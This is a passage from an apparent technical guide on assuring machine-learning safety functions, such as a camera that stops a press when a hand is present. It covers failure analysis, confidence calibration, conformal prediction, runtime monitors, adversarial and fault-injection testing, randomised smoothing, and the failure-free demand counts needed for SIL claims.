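| Train model | The model over-fits | It misses hands in new positions | Compare results across subsets of the data |
| Validate model | Test images derive from training images | The measured miss rate is too low | Collect an independent test set |
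| Deploy model | Nobody monitors performance | Misses increase unnoticed | Log results and keep an earlier version ready |

Some of the template's suggested controls are weak. For "incorrect algorithm selection", it recommends automated tuning of the model's settings, which would not reveal that a different type of algorithm was better. The template is also largely unproven. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs a worked demonstration of its benefits.

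Engineers often rank failures by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The gloved hand might score 10 × 3 × 9 = 270, and dropped frames 10 × 5 × 2 = 100. These scores are not failure rates. A public draft of the space handbook, ECSS's *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023), advised setting the probability of a software failure to 1 unless someone could prove a lower figure mathematically. Severity alone then determines the ranking. This advice was a reasonable response to the lack of credible failure rates, but the published clause on FMEA no longer includes it.

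### Confidence scores and calibration

Once the machine is running, the easiest warning to get is a low confidence score. The builder could make the press stop whenever the model is less than 99.9% confident that no hand is present. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 99 in 100 answers given with 99% confidence are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident after training. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant that the developer chooses using separate data. In the earlier example, dividing the raw scores of 7 and 2 by 2 lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 92.4%.

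For a model with two possible answers, however, temperature scaling does not change how the images rank by confidence. If the gloved hand had a higher confidence score than most empty images before scaling, it will still have one afterward. A threshold that catches the gloved hand will therefore cause as many false alarms as before.

Calibration is also an average. A model can be right for 99% of the images to which it assigns 99% confidence, yet wrong for nearly all of the few that show gloves. Detecting this requires the developer to know which conditions matter and check calibration separately for each.

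### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task with different starting values or different samples of the data. Disagreement between the models is a sign of uncertainty. If five networks estimate the probability of a hand as 1%, 2%, 3%, 40% and 60%, the press should stop even though most of them report no hand. Running five networks takes five times as much computing as running one, and they may all misjudge a gloved hand if none of them was trained on examples with gloves.

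A Gaussian process estimates uncertainty as part of its normal calculation. It assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the stored measurements. In the simplest case, with one exact measurement and a common choice of smoothness, the variance at distance d is

variance = 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

where 1 is the variance with no data at all, and ℓ is the distance over which outputs stay similar. Suppose the stored measurement is from a bearing at 60 °C and ℓ is 10 °C. The variance is 0 at 60 °C, 0.63 at 70 °C and 0.98 at 80 °C, where the model knows almost nothing.

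An engineer can use this figure directly as a warning, but it depends on the assumed smoothness. Once the developer has fixed ℓ, the variance depends only on where the measurements lie, not on their values. If the bearing's behaviour changes abruptly at 65 °C, the model's predictions will be wrong there with little increase in the variance.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can be added to almost any model so that it returns a set of answers instead of one. The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with at least a chosen probability.

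1. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Each example gets a score for how badly the model did, such as one minus its confidence in the true answer.
3. For an acceptable error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order.
4. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

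With 999 examples and an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. If that score is 0.97, the set includes every answer with at least 3% confidence. The press would keep running only if the set contained "no hand" and nothing else.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails when people change to summer clothing, because the new images differ systematically from the old ones. It also fails if the developer counts a hundred frames of the same hand as a hundred examples.

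Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all images. If 1% of the images contain a hand, the method could miss every one and still be right 99% of the time. The developer can avoid this by calibrating only on images of hands. The smallest error rate that n examples can support is then 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one miss in 1,000 requires at least 999 independent examples.

An assessor should ask for more than that minimum, because the guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. For a single set of 999 hands, the true miss rate has about a 37% chance of exceeding one in 1,000. Larger calibration sets reduce this risk, but they don't protect against a change in the inputs.

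### Signals from each algorithm type

The seven types compared earlier differ in which warning signals they supply without an added monitor.

| Type | Signal available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | A prediction interval that widens away from the data | Too narrow if the true relationship is curved |
| Small decision tree | The mix of training examples at each end point | Unchanged for inputs far outside the training data |
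| Tree ensemble | Disagreement between trees | The trees may agree on unfamiliar inputs |
| Gaussian process | Variance | Depends on the assumed smoothness |
| Convolutional network | Softmax confidence | Can be high for wrong answers |
| Reinforcement-learned controller | Sometimes an estimate of future reward | A high expected reward does not mean a safe action |
| Large pretrained model | Probabilities for each word or answer | A likely sentence can be false |

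Linear models and Gaussian processes have the most useful signals, though they rarely suit images. For the press, the developer will probably have to add a separate monitor.

### Unfamiliar and drifting inputs

People use the word "monitor" for devices that check quite different things. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds, using a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

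- Operating-condition monitors check whether the system is being used as intended, for example whether the weather and the aircraft's position are within specified limits.
- Unfamiliar-input monitors check whether an image differs from the training data.
- Model-error monitors try to predict whether this particular model will get this particular image wrong.

Only the last kind targets the failure itself. Dario and colleagues point out that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since a model can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. For example, the missed glove could be in a well-lit image just like those in the training data.

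Unfamiliar-input monitors are still useful. Some measure the distance from a new input to the nearest training examples, using either the input itself or the model's internal values. Others use a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal images, and flag images that it reconstructs badly. Fixed limits on each input are simpler but catch less. For example, a motor's temperature and speed could each be within their limits even though the combination never occurred in training. TR 5469 warns that simple boundaries are unlikely to reveal such gaps when there are many inputs.

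Drift is a gradual change in the inputs, such as images darkening as a lamp dims over months. Each image may look normal on its own, so a drift monitor compares a batch of recent images with the training data. It can prompt maintenance or retraining, but it reacts too slowly to protect the first person affected. It also misses changes in the correct answers that barely alter the images, as may happen when a new tool makes the press dangerous over a wider area.

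### Detection rates in recent tests

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a model-error monitor for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and rejects an image when the two diverge. On 2,693 ordinary photographs with 10,777 labelled people, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

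Three common monitors for unfamiliar inputs barely helped on the same photographs, scoring between 65.1% and 65.5%. The difference supports treating unfamiliarity and error as separate problems.

The 84.5% is not the monitor's detection rate. The detector missed 35.7% of all the people, and at most 15.5% of all the people can have been missed in accepted images. The monitor must therefore have rejected the images containing at least 56% of the missed people. The exact share depends on how many people were in the rejected images.

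Performance fell sharply on unusual images. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, craft objects, tattoos and bad weather, the detector found on average only 34.2% of the people in images that the monitor had accepted. Most of these categories are irrelevant to a factory, but in bad weather the detector still found only 71.4% of the people in accepted images.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a camera that takes 30 images a second would also produce an average of 1.5 false alarms a second, and the press would hardly run. A builder would have to accept fewer detections or combine several images before stopping the press, which takes time.

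*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a better result for a driving system. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The paper attributes a missed failure to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor. This helps whoever has to correct the fault, but the failure still went undetected. With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 79% to 99%, and it applies only to failures like those tested.

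### Diagnostic coverage

To use a detection rate in a claim about an integrity level, engineers need to convert it into diagnostic coverage (DC). This is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect during operation, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

DC = λ(dangerous, detected) / λ(dangerous, all)

The undetected failure rate is the total failure rate multiplied by (1 − DC), where DC is the diagnostic coverage. IEC 61508 uses 60%, 90% and 99% as reference values for low, medium and high coverage. The standard defines diagnostic coverage for random hardware failures, so applying it to a learned component's errors is an analogy that the developer has to justify.

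Suppose the press model makes 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour, or one every 10,000 hours. If every detected error leads to a safe stop, the undetected errors are as follows.

| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous errors per hour | Position in the hourly bands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Outside SIL 1 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁵ | Upper edge of SIL 1 |
| 99% | 10⁻⁶ | Upper edge of SIL 2 |
| 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ | Upper edge of SIL 3 |

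A monitor with 90% coverage brings the model's undetected error rate down to the SIL 1 limit, which leaves none of the allowed failure rate for the camera, the controller or the brake. If the monitor catches only 50% of errors in the field, the undetected rate is five times the limit. Small samples create similar uncertainty about coverage. If the driving monitor's results applied to the press, 93.5% coverage would leave 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ undetected errors per hour, which is inside the SIL 1 band, but 79% would leave 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is outside it.

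Checking the coverage in service would be slow. At 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour, observing 30 takes about 300,000 machine-hours. Developers therefore tend to measure coverage on errors they provoke deliberately, with fog, glare or altered images. The result depends on the mix they choose, because a monitor may detect heavy fog easily but miss most gloved hands.

### Monitors that fail on the same inputs

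Coverage can fall in the field because the monitor and the model share a weakness. If both were trained on the factory's photographs, neither was trained on gloved hands. A monitor that uses the same camera as the model also misses a hand hidden behind the workpiece, however different its software is.

The ECSS handbook advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". It describes a spacecraft that approaches another in orbit and uses a learned component to estimate the distance from images. A Kalman filter, a conventional method that predicts the next position from earlier ones, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. An estimate outside that range raises an alarm.

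TR 5469 is less strict. It allows a learned monitor if the developer justifies its independence from the main model, and lists ways to make the two more diverse, including different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. However, one of its examples is a small network trained on the main model's output to predict how reliable that output is, and such a network could easily inherit the main model's errors.

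The strict rule is a sensible default, but it would exclude some of the most effective monitors for images. A Kalman filter needs a quantity that changes predictably, and the appearance of a hand in a press does not change predictably. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor is a learned network that relies partly on the detector's internal values, and it clearly outperformed the unfamiliar-input monitors on ordinary photographs. A developer who uses a learned monitor should measure its coverage on the main model's actual errors, separately for each condition in the FMEA. Multiplying the two miss rates as if they were independent would usually underestimate the combined miss rate.

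### Reaching a safe state in time

Detecting a failure prevents harm only if the system can then reach a safe state in time. For the press, that means stopping before a hand reaches the tool. Suppose a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the brake takes 0.15 seconds to stop the press. The hand travels 30 centimetres in that time. If the monitor waits for three images at 30 per second to avoid false alarms, that adds 0.1 seconds and another 20 centimetres. The protected zone must therefore extend at least 50 centimetres from the tool, before any allowance for computing time.

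An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so if a monitor rejects the runway detector's output during landing, the aircraft still needs the runway's location. It may be able to climb away and try again, but only with enough height, speed and fuel. Handing control to the pilot also takes time. If the pilot needs five seconds to understand the situation, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels 350 metres in that time.

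The IET warns about this kind of handover because people who supervise a largely automatic system get little practice and have to act under stress. It asks designers to ensure that a person can bring the system to a safe state in time after any foreseen failure. TR 5469 applies the same test to automatic back-ups, since a system's inertia can carry it into danger even after the back-up has taken over. ECSS points out that the back-up can also pass through unsafe states on the way to a safe one.

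The consequences of a false alarm differ too. An unnecessary stop wastes the press operator's time, though frequent stops tempt people to switch the monitor off. An unnecessary climb shortly before touchdown has its own risks. A monitor with 90% coverage might therefore be acceptable on a press and unsuitable for an aircraft, even if the models it monitors fail equally often.

### Records for investigating incidents

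After an accident, investigators first need to reproduce the output. This requires the exact input, before any compression, and the exact version of the model. They also need the settings used to prepare the image, the versions of the software and processor, and any stored information that influenced the result, such as an average of recent readings. If the model uses random numbers, the log must include the starting value. The log should also include the monitor's score, its threshold and the machine's response. Investigators need accurate clocks to put the events in order, and the IET recommends protecting time data from unauthorised changes.

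When a safety check rejects an output, ECSS suggests logging the inputs and outputs of both the model and the check, along with values from just before the rejection. This is useful but misses the most important cases, because a confident wrong answer passes the check and triggers no recording. The press also needs triggers that don't depend on the check, such as the emergency-stop button, an injury report or a near miss that an operator notices.

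Recording everything is rarely practical. A black-and-white camera that takes 30 images a second at 640 × 480 pixels produces about 800 gigabytes of uncompressed data a day. A buffer that overwrites its oldest images needs only about 550 megabytes to hold the last minute, and a trigger can save its contents. Random samples from normal operation are also worth keeping, because they may reveal misses that nobody noticed and show how the inputs have changed.

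With these records, an investigator can run the same input through the same model. If the wrong answer recurs, the cause is systematic, and explanation methods and the training records can help locate it. Schmitt and colleagues suggest going back through their template to find the step that failed, then updating it. If the answer is different, the investigator should suspect the hardware, the timing or an incomplete log before the training data. The manufacturer must archive every released version of the model, since a retrained one may no longer make the error.

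## Does it demonstrate resilience?

An investigation can explain why a press failed to detect a hand, but developers also need to find out in advance what else could cause that failure. The last screening question, whether the algorithm can "demonstrate resilience", covers this, although the IET's flyer defines neither word.

### Resilience and related properties

The ISO/IEC standard *Systems and software engineering* (2026) describes resilience as a system's capability to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity. A note to the definition in an earlier draft (2024) adds that a system may have to do something different under adversity from what it does normally. If the press's camera system has oil on its lens, for example, it doesn't have to recognise hands, but it does have to stop the press.

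| Property | What it describes | Press example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the output is right on a given set of inputs | The model misses one hand in 1,000 test images of hands |
| Robustness | How little performance changes when inputs or surroundings change | It misses two in 1,000 when the lamp dims |
| Reliability | How dependably the system works under stated conditions for a stated time | It runs for a year in a clean, well-lit workshop without a dangerous failure |
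| Resilience | Whether the system stays safe, or becomes safe again, when conditions depart from what was expected | The press stops when oil covers the lens and restarts after cleaning |

A component can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that always reports "no hand" is perfectly robust, because no change in the image affects its output, but it provides no protection.

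Standards classify robustness differently. The draft on resilience treats it as one of 14 means to resilience, while ISO/IEC's quality model for AI systems places it under reliability. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a draft on testing the robustness of neural networks, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can demonstrate that, so this draft requires developers to state which changes the network should withstand.

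### What a component has to withstand

Some adverse conditions are ordinary, such as sensor noise, vibration, rain or a dim lamp, while others are missing from the training data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which shifts every reading even though the process hasn't changed.

An attacker can manipulate a machine-learning system before or after training. The IET describes someone adding sunglasses to the training images of a face-recognition system, so that anyone wearing sunglasses can later enter a hazardous site. After training, an attacker can alter what the sensor receives, for instance by defacing a road sign.

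Hardware faults affect the calculation itself. Radiation or electrical disturbance can flip a memory cell from 0 to 1 and change one of the model's parameters.

### Over-fitting, leakage and missing data

The IET's consideration (e) lists over-fitting, data leakage, under-representation and adversarial examples. The first three arise during development and each cause a different problem, while adversarial examples are an outside threat.

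Over-fitting makes the model fragile. If every training image shows the same scratched workbench, the model may depend on the scratches and perform worse when someone replaces the bench. TR 5469 recommends using smaller models where they meet the other objectives. It also suggests regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that it can't depend on any single unit. Developers can detect over-fitting with cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts, train five models, and test each one on the part left out of its training.

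Data leakage makes test results misleading, whether or not the model is fragile. Suppose a developer has 1,000 video frames of each of 20 operators. If the developer splits the 20,000 frames at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images, and a model can do well by remembering them. Cross-validation on random frames has the same fault. Training on 16 operators and testing on the other four measures how well the model works on a new person. Leakage is common even among researchers. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) reports it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

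Poor performance on under-represented cases can barely affect average accuracy. If 20 of 20,000 images show gloves, a model that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. TR 5469 suggests including rare, high-impact events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. A developer who does this in a test set must reweight the results to match real frequencies before quoting a failure rate.

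### Tests on corrupted and shifted data

ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods for neural networks (2023) distinguishes demonstrating robustness from proving it, and accepts statistical analysis as a demonstration. The most common statistical method is to compare performance on normal test data and on altered copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) established this method for images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity.

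The draft on robustness testing requires developers to set and justify a limit on the drop in performance before the test. They have to test disturbances separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Six disturbances make 15 pairs, so someone has to decide which pairs matter. The draft also recommends repeating the assessment if deployment changes the numerical precision, because a network that passes on a workstation may behave differently on the machine's processor.

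A limit on the drop in performance alone is a poor criterion for a safety function. Suppose one model misses 0.1% of hands in clear images and 0.5% in blurred ones, while another misses 5% and 5.1%. The second has the smaller drop, but it misses about ten times as many hands in blurred images. A developer who wants to claim an integrity level also needs a limit on the miss rate in each condition.

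A small drop in performance can also be misleading if the model has already trained on the same disturbances. Li, Klein, Brendel and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the older corruption tests now have this problem, because models train on huge collections of web images that already include blur and compression. They created six new distortions that such collections are unlikely to contain. These were difficult for many current models, although the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants. A press builder who trains and tests with the same artificial blur has a smaller version of this problem, so some of the tests should use real oil on a real lens.

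### Adversarial tests

Random noise is a weak test of resilience to attack. Suppose a model scores a 640 × 480 image by multiplying each of its 307,200 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Random changes of 0.01 in each pixel mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.06. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that together they move the score by about 31. The picture looks the same to a person in both cases. Deep networks are not linear, but crafted changes can accumulate in a similar way.

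In an adversarial test, the developer searches for input changes, within a stated limit, that make the output wrong, and counts how often the search succeeds. Any such change proves a weakness, but a different method might find changes that this search missed. TR 5469 names two defences, MagNet and Defense-GAN, that researchers later defeated in some cases. The testers should therefore know about the defence and design their attacks to defeat it.

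Results for a model may not carry over to the product that contains it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attack meant to hide the sign has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach. The same memory could also prolong the effect of an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there.

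How much adversarial testing a function needs depends on who could attack it. TR 5469 accepts that protection may be unnecessary if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. This exemption is a poor fit for a press, because operators sometimes disable guards to work faster, and TR 5469 also says that risk assessment covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Adversarial tests don't produce a failure rate that can be compared with the SIL bands. An attacker chooses the worst input, so the result doesn't show how often that input would occur by chance, and nobody can estimate from a test set how often attacks will happen.

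### Hardware fault injection

To test resilience to hardware faults, developers change bits in the stored parameters or intermediate results and observe the effect, which depends heavily on the bit's position. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of the number 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm every other signal in the network. Storing parameters as 8-bit integers limits the damage because even the worst flip leaves the parameter within its normal range.

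TR 5469 reports that deep networks have low vulnerability to random soft errors, which are temporary bit flips that don't damage the hardware. Most flips are harmless, but an attacker can aim for a harmful one. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) accessed rows of memory on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows changed, and obtained eight flips. They used such flips against image classifiers, and in the worst case a single flip reduced accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

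Conventional protection works well against bit flips. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips, although the researchers found that switching it on could slow the models by up to 10%. Regularly checking the stored parameters against a checksum also detects flips, because the correct values are known in advance. TR 5469 mentions training the network with simulated hardware errors as another option.

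Fault injection results are also easier to convert into the failure rates used for integrity levels than the results of other resilience tests, because many hardware faults are random. For example, if the memory has 10⁻⁵ uncorrected flips per hour and 200 of 100,000 randomly injected flips cause the model to miss a hand, the rate of dangerous failures from flips is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The developer can add that to the rates for the rest of the chain. This figure covers only hardware faults, so the developer still needs to estimate the model's recognition errors separately.

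### A guarantee from randomised smoothing

Tests examine selected changes, but a mathematical guarantee covers every change up to a stated size. The verifiers described earlier can provide such a guarantee by analysing the network's calculations, but some checks never finish. Randomised smoothing avoids this analysis and works with a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact limit of its guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

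1. The software makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel.
2. The network classifies each copy.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the output.

Let p₁ be the probability that the network gives the most frequent answer for a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The output can't change as long as the image changes by less than

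R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixels.

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the calculation is

R = 0.25 × [2.326 − (−2.326)] ≈ 1.16

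The proof uses the least robust network that could give these probabilities. In that network, a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that produce the top answer from the rest, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. Moving the image a distance d lowers the top answer's position from 2.326 to 2.326 − d/σ standard deviations and raises the runner-up's from −2.326 to −2.326 + d/σ. The two are equal when d/σ = 2.326, so d = 1.16. Both answers then have a probability of 50%, and moving the image any further could change the output. Every other network with the same probabilities withstands at least as large a change.

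In practice nobody knows p₁ exactly, so the software estimates a lower limit from a sample. Even if the network gives the same answer for every copy, it takes 688 copies to show with 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.99. At 30 images a second, this would require more than 20,000 network calculations per second. Developers can instead calculate the guarantee for a test set before release and use fewer copies in service, but then they don't have a guarantee for each new image.

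### What the guarantee leaves out

The radius of 1.16 is small compared with everyday changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows one pixel to change from black to white, but not two. Spread evenly over a 640 × 480 image, it allows each pixel to change by about 0.002, or half a grey level in an 8-bit image. Fog that changes every pixel by 0.2 produces a total change of about 111, nearly a hundred times the radius. A hand in an unusual posture might change 10,000 pixels by 0.3 each, for a total of 30.

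The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that simple image perturbations often can't describe real shifts such as changes in the weather. It suggests using generative models to learn these shifts and then verifying the network against them. The guarantee would then depend on how realistic the generated shifts were, as with the image generator for taxiing aircraft described earlier.

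Protecting a model against small changes may even make it worse at handling larger ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes, Shlens and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that training with random noise or adversarial examples helped image classifiers withstand noise and blur but reduced their accuracy in fog and at altered contrast. A press builder who trains a model to obtain a guarantee therefore has to repeat the weather tests afterwards.

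The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right. If the network reports "no hand" for a gloved hand in 99% of the noisy copies, smoothing guarantees that this wrong answer will stay the same.

### Robustness and accuracy

Smoothing requires a network that can classify very noisy images, and training for this reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' network with σ = 0.25 correctly classified 67% of ordinary images, and 49% were both correct and guaranteed up to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the network correctly classified 57%, and 37% were both correct and guaranteed up to a radius of 1.

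Tsipras, Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a trade-off can be unavoidable. In their example, a model has one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and many weak clues that are individually almost useless. Averaging the weak clues gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who can shift each one slightly can reverse them all. If the strong clue is right with probability p, a model whose normal error rate is at most δ can be right under attack at most

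δ × p / (1 − p)

of the time. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this is 19%. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time in both situations.

Researchers disagree about whether real images resemble this example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four common data sets. These distances were typically much larger than the changes used in adversarial tests, so a model can in principle be both accurate and robust to those changes. They blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy.

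Later results partly support them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained image generator to remove the added noise before classification. Without training a special classifier, they raised to 71% the share of ImageNet answers that were both correct and guaranteed at a radius of 0.5. The trade-off therefore depends partly on the method, but no one has eliminated it.

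For a safety function, overall accuracy is the wrong measure of the performance lost through robust training. If the training causes more unnecessary press stops but no more missed hands, the loss affects production but not the operator's safety.

### Type, training or system

The IET's "it" suggests that resilience belongs to the algorithm. Types do have characteristic strengths and weaknesses, although a particular model may differ.

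| Type | Usually copes with | Often fails under |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Small noise, because the weights limit its effect | A faulty extreme reading, which can move the output without limit |
| Small decision tree | Extreme readings, because it can only return stored answers | Noise close to a threshold |
| Tree ensemble | Noise in one of many inputs | Changes that cross several thresholds together |
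| Gaussian process | Inputs far from its data, if the system acts on the rising variance | Abrupt changes in behaviour between measurements |
| Convolutional network | Small shifts in an object's position | Crafted changes and unfamiliar lighting |
| Reinforcement-learned controller | Disturbances included in its simulator | Sequences of events that the simulator never produced |
| Large pretrained model | Common image corruptions and varied wording | Manipulated text or images |

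Experiments with the board game Go suggest that changing the type of algorithm or its training is often not enough to make it resilient. KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, loses to opponents that exploit a blind spot about encircled groups of stones. Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2025) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Freshly trained attackers still won 91% of games against a version trained on examples of the attack, 81% against one trained repeatedly against new attackers, and 78% against one that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. A factory rarely has such persistent opponents, but a Go program should be easier to defend because the game has fixed rules and no sensor noise.

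TR 5469 favours an architecture that can tolerate a failure safely over only improving the quality of the AI. The IET similarly says developers may need conventional safety measures around a component that lacks robustness. For the press, a sharpness check that stops the machine when the lens is dirty may add more resilience than another month of training on blurred images.

The surrounding system can't compensate for every weakness in the model, however. It can respond only to problems it detects, and if the model misclassifies a clear image of a gloved hand, a conventional check will find nothing wrong with the image. Unless another device protects the operator, better training data are the main defence against that error. Resilience is therefore best claimed for the whole system, with separate evidence for what the model withstands and what the other parts detect.

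### What resilience evidence adds to a SIL claim

A measured failure rate holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Resilience tests show how that rate changes when the mix changes.

Suppose a camera has to stop a robot when someone enters a locked cell, which happens less than once a year. The figures below are illustrative and ignore the rest of the safety chain.

| Condition | People missed | Share of demands in the test | Share of demands in a dusty winter |
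|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.1% | 90% | 72% |
| Glare | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Dirty lens | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Overall miss rate | | 0.27% | 1.15% |

The test result is within the SIL 2 band for functions that act on demand, where the failure limit is 1%. In winter, the unchanged model is only within SIL 1. The National Academies' committee proposes training models to keep risk below a limit across a range of mixes of conditions. It also warns that a single model made robust to every mix may be too conservative to perform well.

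If the model missed no more than 1% of people in every listed condition, the limit would hold for any mix of them, but it misses more than that when the lens is dirty. The developer could improve the model's performance on images from a dirty lens, or add a check that stops the robot whenever the lens is dirty. Smoke isn't in the table, so the developer must test the model in smoke, exclude smoke from the operating conditions and enforce that exclusion, or protect people from the robot by other means.

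## From the answers to an integrity level

The developer of the camera that stops a robot when someone enters its locked cell might have four favourable answers: the network suits the task and stays fixed in service, engineers have tested its explanations on planted faults, a monitor catches most of its errors, and the network copes with glare and dust. Because the safety function needs SIL 2, the developer still has to show that the function fails on no more than 1% of demands and that its development guarded against systematic failures well enough for that level. The four answers support both claims but aren't enough to establish either.

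### Counting failure-free demands

The direct way to support the claim about failures is to send people into the cell and count how often the camera misses them. If each demand fails with probability p, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer needs enough demands that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

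n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For SIL 2, p is 0.01 and n is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If the camera stops the robot on all 299 demands, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the camera fails on fewer than 1% of demands.

For a continuous function with λ dangerous failures per hour, the chance of T failure-free hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3 / λ.

| Level | Limit on demand | Failure-free demands | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours |
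|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Braband and Schäbe also give 300 million hours for SIL 4, but they give 3 million for SIL 1, ten times the figure above. Three million hours would demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁶, the boundary with SIL 2, so they seem to have used opposite ends of the bands for the two levels. A fleet of a thousand machines running day and night would collect 300,000 hours in less than a fortnight, but would need 34 years to collect 300 million.

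These counts are minimums. If the camera misses one person during the test, the developer needs 473 demands for SIL 2 instead of 299. The limits apply to the whole safety function, including the controller and the brake. In an example for SIL 1, Braband and Schäbe divide the permitted failure probability of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the algorithm. The algorithm's limit is then 0.05, so it needs 59 failure-free demands instead of 29.

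A model that barely meets the required level will probably fail the test. A camera that misses 0.5% of people, half the SIL 2 limit, has a 22% chance of passing a test of 299 demands, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. In practice, the developer needs a model several times better than the level requires.

### What the count assumes

The formula treats each demand as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. Three hundred frames of one person crossing the cell therefore count as one demand. Even 299 separate entries into the cell give the developer little evidence if the same three technicians make all of them in the same overalls.

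The test demands also have to match service conditions. The illustrative camera in the previous section missed 0.27% of people in the test and 1.15% in a dusty winter. It would have a 45% chance of passing all 299 demands in the test conditions, but its winter miss rate would be too high for SIL 2.

Someone also has to notice every failure. This is easy in a staged test, but in service a person the camera misses may walk out unhurt, and nobody records the failure. Counting hours in service as failure-free therefore requires an independent record of who entered.

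Finally, the model has to stay the same. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains why this matters more for learned components than for conventional software. Engineers can usually trace what a change to conventional software affects and repeat only the relevant tests, but retraining can alter a model's answers to any input, including ones it handled correctly before, and nobody can predict which answers will change. If the developer retrains the camera with added photographs of people in dust masks, the count has to restart from zero.

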